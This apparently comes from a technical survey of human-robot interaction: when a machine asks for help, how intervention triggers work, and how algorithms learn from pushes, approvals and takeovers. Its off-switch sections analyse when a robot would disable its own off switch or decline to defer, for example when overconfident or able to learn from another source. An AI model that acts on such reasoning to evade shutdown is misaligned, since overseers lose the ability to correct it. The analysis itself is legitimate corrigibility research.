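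Horvitz's email assistant, LookOut, let users set either the utilities or the thresholds. It also handled the timing of help separately. Users wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer it for those messages.

This depends on how accurate $p$ is. If the grasping software reports $p = 0.9$ in cases where users want the action only 70% of the time, it will act when it should ask, and get 0.1 on average instead of 0.36.

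### Why a machine might accept a veto

Asking is useful only if the answer is informative. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds a theory of deference on this point. It models a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

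Suppose a robot's action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. A rational human who knows the action's value will allow it when it's good and veto it when it's bad, so deferring has an expected value of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and that it's strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without a rule requiring obedience.

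Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e.$$

At $e = 0.4$ this is 0.2, the same as acting immediately, so deferring has no advantage. If the delay or distraction of consulting the human subtracts a further $c$, deferring is better only when $e + c$ is below 0.4. With an operator who errs 10% of the time, the robot should ask when $c$ is below 0.3.

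The more confident a machine is, the more reliable a human must be for it to defer to them. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 0.9 and deferring to someone who errs with probability $e$ is worth $0.95 - e$, so it defers only if $e$ is below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the machine defers only if it expects the human to be wrong less often than its own best guess. Refusing to defer can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is driving a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

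A fixed error rate is probably too pessimistic for most adults, who are better at spotting disasters than minor mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a human whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about the action's value $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[q'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

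Here $q(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$, and $q'(U)$ is how steeply it rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human is good at telling good actions from bad ones. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human vetoed actions at random.

The more serious objection is that all these quantities are the machine's own beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a game in which Nature draws the action's value and the robot has only a subjective belief about it, which may be inaccurate. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, when the true probability is 60%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates 0.98 for acting and 0.89 for deferring, so it acts, even though acting is actually worth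 0.2 and deferring 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave misspecified models to future work but warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. Making the machine extremely uncertain doesn't solve the problem, because it then can't identify which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, a machine with more actions to choose from lost more value when they made it more likely to wait.

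In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate the human's utilities. The paper proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those utilities. An uncertain robot may still disable the switch. The proof also assumes that both parties know the prior probabilities, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

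The original theory is limited by two further assumptions. First, it assumes that the robot can learn about the action only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself. Second, the game has only one round, so it doesn't cover what a machine learns from being overridden repeatedly. The basic trade-off is still general, and arises, for example, when a language-model agent has to choose between acting and asking for approval.

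### Learning when to call for help

To apply either theory, a robot has to estimate how likely it is to fail. Hoque and colleagues' algorithm, ThriftyDAgger, learns to recognize two warning signs while a person trains the robot by taking over and demonstrating what to do.

An unfamiliar state is one warning sign. An algorithm can detect it by training several copies of the policy on different samples of the human's demonstrations and measuring how much their actions disagree. Large disagreement suggests that the demonstrations don't cover the present state. But a familiar state can also be dangerous. A robot may have moved a fork towards someone's mouth many times and still have little room for error.

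ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates risk. It trains a critic to predict the probability that the robot will complete the task, with later success counting for less. The risk is 1 minus this prediction. The robot calls for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.

The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to what the human is doing and the risk is below a second, lower threshold. If the two thresholds were the same, control could flip back and forth whenever the risk hovered around that value.

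The supervisor sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds by hand. With a budget of 1%, the robot calls for help in states whose novelty or risk exceeds that of 99% of the states it has visited. In the main simulation, 1.15% of steps triggered a novelty switch and 0.79% triggered a risk switch. Each rate is close to the budget, but together they add up to nearly twice the budget.

This method controls how many alarms a robot raises but not how accurate they are. Each robot flags roughly the worst 1% of its states, so one that fails often will leave many failures unflagged, and one that hardly ever fails will raise many false alarms.

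Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated task in which a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. They compared it with HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to intervene, and with two robot-gated methods. SafeDAgger hands control to the human when it predicts that the human would act differently from the robot, and LazyDAgger adds a stricter condition for returning control to the robot.

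| Method | Interventions per attempt in training | Human actions per attempt in training | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 |

Removing either novelty or risk reduced ThriftyDAgger's success to 49 out of 100, so both seem to matter. But the human supplied more than twice as many actions per attempt as with HG-DAgger, so some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from longer demonstrations rather than better-timed ones. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 12 times out of 15 and HG-DAgger 10 times, a difference too small to show which is better.

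### What a takeover costs

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the human as

$$\text{burden} = N(L+I),$$

where $N$ is the expected number of interventions, $I$ is the number of actions in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching to human control and back, measured in time steps. By this formula, the ring task imposed a burden of $0.88L + 43.6$ with ThriftyDAgger and $1.49L + 20.3$ with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less burdensome only if each intervention loses more than about 38 steps to switching, which is a lot in a task that lasts at most 175.

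However, the formula doesn't count the effort of watching, which can matter a lot. In Hoque and colleagues' user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot called for help, but with HG-DAgger they watched the robots the whole time. Even so, the robots completed an average of only 5.1 tasks with HG-DAgger, compared with 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger.

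Participants reported more frustration and mental load with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suggest that three robots were too many to monitor at once with HG-DAgger, and that SafeDAgger interrupted people too often. SafeDAgger called for 22.1 interventions per session, compared with 7.9 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's users found 33.0 pairs of cards, compared with 20.9 for LazyDAgger's.

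In this study, a robot that needed help stood still until the person was ready, but a moving vehicle may not be able to wait. Chiou and colleagues' robot had a top speed of 0.4 metres per second, so it could travel 1.2 metres in the three seconds an operator might take to understand the situation and respond. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 90 metres in that time. At that speed, the alarm has to sound before the danger is obvious, which means more false alarms.

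False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a detector is good. Suppose a robot needs help at 10 out of every 1,000 moments, and the detector catches 90% of these but also goes off at 5% of the others. It will raise 9 useful alarms and about 50 false ones. A person who gets so many false alarms may respond slowly, or not at all. If the designer raises the alarm threshold to prevent this, the detector will miss more moments when the robot needs help.

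### Letting the machine rescue itself

The robot can also reduce the burden by calling on a second automatic controller before it calls on a person. Deng, Gao and colleagues apply this in *UniIntervene* (June 2026) to robots that practise by reinforcement learning under human supervision. They argue that most human effort in such training goes into getting the robot unstuck rather than preventing catastrophes.

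Their trigger uses the trend in a learned value, $V_t$, which runs from about 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. The value often dips briefly during a normal grasp, so a low value alone isn't a good reason to intervene. UniIntervene instead measures how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big),$$

where $\Delta V_t$ is the change in value at step $t$. If the value has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, each step adds a shortfall and $R_t$ is about 0.02. A network learns to predict $R_t$, and the published rule triggers a recovery when the prediction is zero or more. In effect, the robot has to make progress at a rate that would finish the task in 200 steps. A slow but careful approach could therefore set off a false alarm.

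Once triggered, UniIntervene searches a memory of earlier trouble for the situation most like the current one and retrieves a better state that the robot later reached. A separate recovery policy then steers the robot towards that state. The human can still take over if this doesn't work.

Deng and colleagues tested UniIntervene on five tasks with a real robot arm, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module into its slot. The baseline was HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method in which a person decides when to correct the robot. UniIntervene reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. After training, the robot succeeded in 88% of attempts with UniIntervene and 81% with HIL-SERL. The paper's headline improvement of 8.6% is relative. The absolute difference is seven successes in 100 attempts, which could easily be chance.

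The trigger scored 0.88 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. But the test's correct answers came from applying rules to the system's own value function. If that function rates a hopeless situation as promising, the trigger can miss the failure and still score perfectly. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor value estimate could make the trigger fire too early or too late. On two of the tasks, removing the memory left the F1 score unchanged but reduced success from 95% to 85%, so success depended on where the system went next as well as on the timing of the intervention.

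UniIntervene's trigger is fixed before the robot starts practising, even though a robot needs less help as it improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the trigger with a scheduler that keeps learning. The scheduler chooses among the robot's current policy, a controller that steers the robot back towards a demonstrated path, and a program that combines basic movements for the task. It learns the value of each choice from the results, with a small penalty for using assistance.

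A scheduler like this could keep using the assistance and never detect that the policy had improved. Lin and colleagues therefore make it run the policy unassisted at regular intervals. These trial periods get longer if the robot makes enough progress without straying too far from the demonstrated path. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88%.

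Across five tasks and 300 test attempts, UniIntervene++ succeeded 89.67% of the time. HIL-SERL and the original UniIntervene both succeeded 83.67% of the time, so the original's apparent advantage over HIL-SERL in success rate didn't reappear on this partly different set of tasks. Humans were in control for 0.77% of training steps with UniIntervene++, compared with 18.84% with UniIntervene and 54.03% with HIL-SERL.

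Human and automatic assistance together still took up 56.04% of the robot's training steps. In tests on two tasks, success fell to zero without the movement program. Much of the supervisor's job had therefore passed to a program prepared for the task, and the intervention rate doesn't include the time needed to prepare it.

### When both parties want the controls

Two-way switching works smoothly only if each party accepts the other's decisions. Chiou and colleagues' design assumes the operator is willing to give up control when the software takes it and to accept it when the software hands it over. In their experiment with a physical robot, this assumption failed often enough that they name "conflict for control" as one of the two main challenges for mixed-initiative systems, along with getting the software to take context into account.

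Operators switch modes when performance drops, but Chiou and colleagues' earlier trials showed that some also switch to return to a mode they prefer or because they expect trouble. The software measures only the robot's speed and its lack of progress. If an operator stops to check whether a shape in the rubble is a person, the software will treat the pause as a failure and hand control to the autopilot.

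Even if the operator can always override the software, it may try to take control again. A gap between the thresholds for taking and returning control, as in ThriftyDAgger, would prevent some rapid switching. It would also help to treat the operator's response as evidence of whether they want help. In Horvitz's terms, $p$ should fall when they take back control. Chiou and colleagues' rule doesn't use this response as an input, so if the operator takes back control and keeps the robot still, the error can build up and trigger another switch.

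## What does a human correction tell the learner?

When a user overrides a robot, they change what it does in the moment. Whether it behaves differently next time depends on how its learning algorithm interprets the override. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of tea across a desk and the user pushes it down. The user might want the cup closer to the desk or farther from their face, or they might have bumped the arm by accident. The algorithm needs a model of the person to tell these explanations apart.

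Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) note in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that robot controllers usually treat a person's push as a disturbance and don't try to learn from it. The arm yields while the person pushes and goes back to its original path when they let go, so the person has to push it again on the next trip.

People can correct a machine in many other ways, and the obvious interpretation can be wrong for any of them:

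| Signal | Usual interpretation | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement action | This is the right action here | The person is improvising, or finds the controls awkward |
| Timing of a takeover | The robot has just made a mistake | The mistake came earlier, or the person simply wants to drive |
| No takeover | The behaviour is acceptable | The person isn't watching |
| Directional signal, such as "more to the left" | The action should change in this direction | The person wants a smaller change than the algorithm makes |
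| Physical push | The planned path is wrong | The push also changed something the person was happy with |
| Approval or disapproval | The action is good or bad | The action is better or worse than the person expected |
| Comparison | One behaviour is better than the other | The person looked at only one of several differences |

### Corrections as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single model that covers most of these signals. It treats what the person did as a choice from a set of options, and translates each option into a path for the robot. Pressing the off switch, for example, corresponds to the path on which the arm stops where it is. Leaving the switch alone corresponds to the path the arm was about to follow. The model assumes that the person is noisily rational, which means that they are more likely to choose options with higher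 rewards but sometimes choose worse ones:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

Here $c$ is the person's choice, $C$ is the set of options, $\psi(c)$ is the path corresponding to $c$, and $r$ is the reward the person has in mind. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best one. The learner can then use Bayes' rule to treat each choice as evidence about the reward.

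Suppose the arm is about to carry the tea over a laptop. The algorithm assigns a 50% probability to the user worrying about spills, which would make continuing worth −3, and 50% to the user caring only about speed, which would make it worth 1. Stopping is worth 0 either way, and $\beta = 1$. A user who worries about spills would press the off switch with probability 0.95, and one who cares only about speed would press it with probability 0.27. A press therefore raises the probability that the user worries about spills to 78%. Not pressing is also evidence, and in this example it's stronger, since it lowers that probability from 50% to 6%.

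That calculation assumes that the user is watching. If they look at the arm only half the time, and never press the switch without looking, a press is as informative as before, but the absence of a press lowers the probability only to 38%. An algorithm that treats every missing press as approval can assign high confidence to behaviour that nobody has checked.

For a comparison between two paths, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also common in the preference training of language models:

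$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred to } \xi_2) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}+e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r(\xi_1)-r(\xi_2))}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a person prefers a path whose reward is higher by 1 about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 about 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so a comparison can't show whether both paths are excellent or both are terrible. Jeon and colleagues illustrate a related limitation with a robot that can cross a rug or go around it. If both paths end at the goal, the person's preference gives information about the rug but not about the goal. A full demonstration gives information about both, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

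An algorithm can combine several kinds of signal by multiplying their probabilities, as long as the signals are independent once the reward is known. It can also choose which kind to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the algorithm knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. The person's choice of signal can also be informative. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm probably thinks a nudge wouldn't be enough.

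*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the model to define six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and off signals. The model's weak point is that the algorithm often has to guess which options the person had. If a joystick can move the arm only forwards or sideways, a user who wants to go diagonally has to zigzag. An algorithm that assumes every movement was available would infer that the user likes zigzags. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

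### Learning from a push

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues applied this kind of model to physical pushes in 2017, and the 2021 paper gives the full derivation. The robot scores a path $\xi$ by adding up its features, such as how low the arm carries the cup, with a weight for each:

$$R(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi).$$

$\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals along the path $\xi$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. The robot has the features but not the weights the person would choose, so it starts with an estimate, $\hat\theta$, and plans the path $\xi_R$ that scores highest under that estimate.

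A push moves the arm at only one moment, so the method has to work out what the person wanted for the rest of the path. It bends the planned path smoothly towards the push while keeping the start and end fixed, and treats the result, $\xi_H$, as the path the person intended. The choice model then gives, after an approximation of its denominator,

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx \exp\!\big(\theta\cdot[\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)] - \lambda\|\xi_H-\xi_R\|^2\big).$$

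The last term represents the effort of pushing. It doesn't contain $\theta$, so it has no influence on the learned weights. The method looks for weights that make the push likely without moving far from the current estimate, which means maximizing

$$\theta\cdot[\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)] - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

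$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \eta\,[\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)].$$

If a feature's value is higher on the corrected path than on the planned one, the learner raises the feature's weight by the step size times the difference, and it lowers the weight if the value is lower.

Suppose the first feature measures how low the arm carries the cup, and the second how upright the cup stays. The weights are (0.1, 1.0), the planned path has features (0.2, 0.8), and the step size is 1. The user pushes the arm down but accidentally tilts the cup, which gives a corrected path with features (0.5, 0.6). The new weights are

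$$(0.1,\,1.0) + (0.5-0.2,\;0.6-0.8) = (0.4,\,0.8).$$

The robot has learned to carry the cup lower, as the user wanted. But keeping the cup upright used to count ten times as much as keeping it low, and now it counts only twice as much. The robot could therefore tilt the next cup and spill some of the drink, which the user wouldn't expect.

The robot searches for a new best path under the new weights rather than copying the corrected path, and it may need another push. Under these weights, the original plan still scores 0.72 and the corrected path 0.68. Replanning lets a correction carry over to places the person never touched. For example, a robot that learns from a push near one table to stay low can also stay low over a second table.

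Ten people tested the method with a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. On different tasks, the arm tilted the cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. Participants used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning arm than with an arm that yielded to pushes but returned to its plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 and the other arm's at 1.7. They didn't find the learning arm any more predictable. One said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

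The conditions were favourable because the researchers decided what the arm should do, showed participants the desired path beforehand, and left only one weight unknown in each task, for a feature the robot already represented. The study shows that the arm can learn from a push in such simple cases, but it couldn't reveal whether the arm would also learn something unintended, as in the tilted-cup example.

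### One feature at a time

To reduce accidental learning, Losey and colleagues also tried assuming that a person means to change only one feature with each push. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, the first feature changed by 0.3 and the second by 0.2, so the new weights are (0.4, 1.0) and the robot still keeps the cup upright. But if the push had reduced the second feature by 0.4, the robot would have updated only the second weight, to 0.6, and learned nothing about height.

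The researchers first simulated a person who wanted the coffee carried lower but tended to pull the robot towards their own body. On average, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two rules worked equally well with a simulated person who made no such errors.

The results with 12 real people were mixed. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, updating one weight at a time led to more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, this rule preserved the cup's angle better but learned the height less well, possibly because the robot learned nothing about height from a push that tilted the cup more than it lowered it. In both tasks the rule caused fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt that they had less to undo, though they knew which rule the robot was using.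 The choice of rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard they pushed.

Both rules treat each push as separate evidence, but people sometimes use one push to fix the side effects of another. A user might push the cup down and then twist it upright again. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore proposes interpreting a series of pushes together.

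### Corrections that the robot can't explain

A push can also be about something the robot has no feature for. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, consider a user who wants cups kept close to the table when the robot has no feature for height. The push will probably change features the robot does have, such as the distance to the user, and the robot will adjust the weights on those features instead. Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't solve this, because the robot still only compares the explanations it has, and all of them may be bad.

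Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ along with the weights. If no set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the most likely value of $\beta$ is low, and the robot changes its weights less.

Suppose the robot considers two explanations equally likely before a push. The user may want the cup away from the laptop, which makes pushing left worth 2, down 0.5 and right 0. Or they may want it away from themselves, which makes pushing right worth 2 and the other directions 0. The user pushes down. With $\beta$ fixed at 2, the probability of that push is about 5% under the laptop explanation and 2% under the other. Neither explains the push well, but the robot still becomes 73% confident that the user is worried about the laptop. If it instead starts out considering $\beta$ equally likely to be 0 or 2, it becomes 91% confident that $\beta$ is 0, and its confidence in the laptop explanation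 rises only to 52%.

A low $\beta$ doesn't reveal whether the robot is missing a feature or the user is just being careless. Conversely, Bobu and colleagues note that a robot may be able to explain a push fairly well with the features it has, even though the person cared about something else. This becomes more likely as the robot's set of explanations grows, and the robot may then need many varied corrections to discover the problem. They tested the idea only on motion-planning tasks with few features.

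When the robot finds a correction it can't explain, it can try to expand its list of features. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot learns a new feature with the person's help, then uses the original push to update the weights. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) builds on this approach and also lets the person change the scene instead of moving the robot.

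### Saying which way to change an action

Someone who couldn't steer a car well in a video game might still know that it should turn further to the right. COACH, short for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans", learns from this kind of signal. (An unrelated method with the same acronym learns from approval.) Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, describe the basic rule. When the policy takes an action $a$, the person can respond with $h = 1$ to increase it, $h = -1$ to decrease it or $h = 0$ to leave it alone. Training then moves the policy towards

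$$a_{\text{target}} = a + h\,e,$$

where $e$ is a step size that the designer chooses. If the steering command is 0.2 and $e = 0.5$, a signal to turn further right gives a target of 0.7. The person may have wanted only 0.3, in which case they'll have to correct the car again in the other direction.

The original version adjusts for this by learning to predict the person's signals. If they keep asking for more in similar situations, the prediction approaches 1 and the policy changes quickly. If they alternate between more and less, the prediction stays near 0 and the changes become small.

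Pérez-Dattari and colleagues' version, D-COACH, uses a neural network that learns from camera images. It replaces the prediction with a memory of past corrections that it replays during training. This makes better use of each correction, but old corrections can become misleading, because the target in COACH is only an improvement on what the policy was doing at the time. If further corrections raise the steering command to 1.0, replaying the old target of 0.7 pulls it back down. Imitation methods such as DAgger don't have this problem, because the person supplies what they consider the right action, which remains right as the policy changes. D-COACH limits the problem by discarding the oldest corrections when its memory is full.

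The researchers tested D-COACH on a racing game, a small driving robot and a robot arm. It needed no reward function and could learn useful behaviour in less time than a standard reinforcement learning method needed to make any progress. Some of the evidence comes from a simulated teacher, which was more consistent than most people would be because its corrections always pointed towards the action a well-trained policy would take.

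### "Good" compared with what?

Approval is easier to give than a replacement action, but harder to interpret. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict how much the person would approve of each action in each state, $\hat H(s,a)$, and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. According to *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), TAMER assumes that the person has already considered the long-term consequences, so it doesn't need to plan ahead.

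The person also takes time to react, and by then the machine may be doing something else. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent actions, according to how likely it is that the person was responding to each one. *Deep TAMER* (2017) applied the method to a bowling video game, using a neural network that took the screen image as input. One version applied each signal to actions taken between 0.28 and 4 seconds earlier. After seven minutes of training, the policies scored higher on average than the nine people who had trained them. People can therefore recognize better play than they can produce, at least in a simple game.

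TAMER's interpretation runs into trouble if people change their standards. A trainer may praise a beginner for getting the gripper near the cup, then criticize the same movement once the robot can grasp the cup reliably. TAMER would treat the two judgements as conflicting evidence about one action. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, instead interpret approval as a comparison with what the robot currently does. Their method is the other COACH, this time short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage,

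$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which is the expected total reward after an action minus the value of the state, both under the current policy $\pi$. Suppose moving near the cup leads to an expected reward of 5. While the policy averages 3, the advantage is +2 and the trainer approves. When the policy has improved to an average of 8, the advantage of the same action is −3 and the trainer disapproves, even if the movement still leads to a reward of 5.

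In standard reinforcement learning, a critic can supply this advantage. Here the person replaces the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gives the update as the average of

$$f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters and the feedback $f$ is −1, 0 or 1. Approval makes the action more probable, disapproval makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing. The method also needs a setting for the person's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while the 2019 paper needed just over one second for a different task.

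*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes experiments in which people watched prepared examples of good, average and bad policies. Their feedback depended on the behaviour they had seen before, which is evidence that people's standards shift. Jeon and colleagues' choice model can account for this by treating disapproval as a preference for the behaviour the person expected, even if the robot has never produced it.

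*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of this COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage exactly. A person who can only press "good" or "bad" doesn't provide that, since a slight improvement and a huge one get the same response. Trainers also probably don't all use the same standard. Some may judge the robot against its recent behaviour and others against the finished task, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong standard will misinterpret their feedback.

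### When people take over, and how well they do

Both the timing and the content of a takeover are ambiguous, and learning methods use them differently. HG-DAgger treats the human's actions as examples to imitate. RLIF, a reinforcement learning method, penalizes what the robot was doing just before the takeover. MILE models the person's decision whether to step in as depending on what they would do and what they expect the robot to do. Spencer and colleagues use takeovers to constrain the robot's estimates of value.

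Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, compared some of these assumptions with what people do. Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 training runs recorded about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. To judge the actions, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate reference policy and critic for each task, with a reward only for success.

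They found that a single bad action was a poor explanation for a takeover. According to the reference critic, the robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, just before takeovers as at other times. What differed was progress,

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}),$$

the change over the last $k$ steps in the reference estimate of how close the robot was to success. People tended to step in after this estimate had stopped rising or had started to fall. If so, an algorithm that blames only the robot's last action will often blame the wrong one.

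A rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on bad individual actions, but not very well. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for the other rule. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, so most of the variation in when people step in remains unexplained.

People's corrections were also far from ideal. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the task would take after the person's action and divided this by the number after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person left the robot farther from success than before. The person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

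The corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, and the final policy's actions scored at least as high in the same situations. The researchers attribute this to people and robots often finding different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. They therefore designed their learning algorithm, Q-OIL, to use corrections as suggestions for exploration rather than as answers to copy.

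All of these results depend on the reference critic, which is itself a learned estimate. The step ratio is especially sensitive to errors in it. Because the only reward is for success, an action's value shrinks by a constant factor for each remaining step, and the ratio works out as

$$\frac{\log Q^*(s,a)}{\log Q^*(s,a^*)},$$

where $a^*$ is the reference policy's action. If the critic gives the reference action 0.9 and the person's action 0.7, the ratio is 3.4. If the person's action is really worth 0.8, the ratio should be 2.1. A consistent error of 0.1 could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between corrections and demonstrations. Such an error is plausible, because people take over in awkward situations that a competent reference policy may rarely have visited.

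The reference policy scores a perfect 1 by definition, so the comparison can't show that a person found something better. The critic also rewards speed, so backing away to attempt a safer grasp can look like a mistake. The final policy and the reference policy both learned from the same kind of reward, which may partly explain why the critic scored the final policy's actions higher than the human ones. The results held for every participant, but the researchers scored everyone with the same critic, so an error in it could have affected all the scores.

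The experimental setup may also have influenced the results. Participants watched two camera views and steered with a 3D mouse that controlled only part of the arm's motion, so some of their poor corrections may reflect the interface. The paper also reports that they intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do this, it's less surprising that takeovers followed stalled progress. Nothing could break in the simulation, either. If a real robot were holding tea above a laptop, people would probably step in to prevent a spill even when progress hadn't stalled.

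## How is a policy trained to imitate corrections?

The simplest way to learn from a correction is to copy it. The algorithm adds the person's actions to the training data and fits the policy to them, as it would with ordinary demonstrations. This requires no reward, but the corrections must be worth copying, and often they are not.

Corrections are useful because they come from situations that demonstrations rarely cover. Someone who is good at carrying tea keeps the cup well away from the edge of the desk, so their demonstrations show little of what to do near the edge. A policy trained on these demonstrations will occasionally make a small error that moves the arm slightly off the demonstrated path. The policy's next action is then less reliable, and another error moves the arm further off. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data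 and those that arise when the policy acts.

### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on how much harm this can do. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Then

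$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100. But 100 steps can't cost more than 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the policy agrees with the expert 99% of the time.

Suppose the first mistake knocks the cup over, and every step from then on counts as a failure. The policy has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, and on average 37 of the 100 steps are failures. In a task twice as long, the average is 114 out of 200, about three times as many. If the policy could recover immediately from each mistake, one step in 100 would fail on average.

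The bound is much better if training gives the policy a low error rate in the states that it reaches itself. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate in those states, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. A replacement changes the total cost only if the two would act differently, which happens with average probability $\epsilon$. When they do differ, the replacement adds at most $u$. The $T$ replacements therefore add at most $uT\epsilon$.

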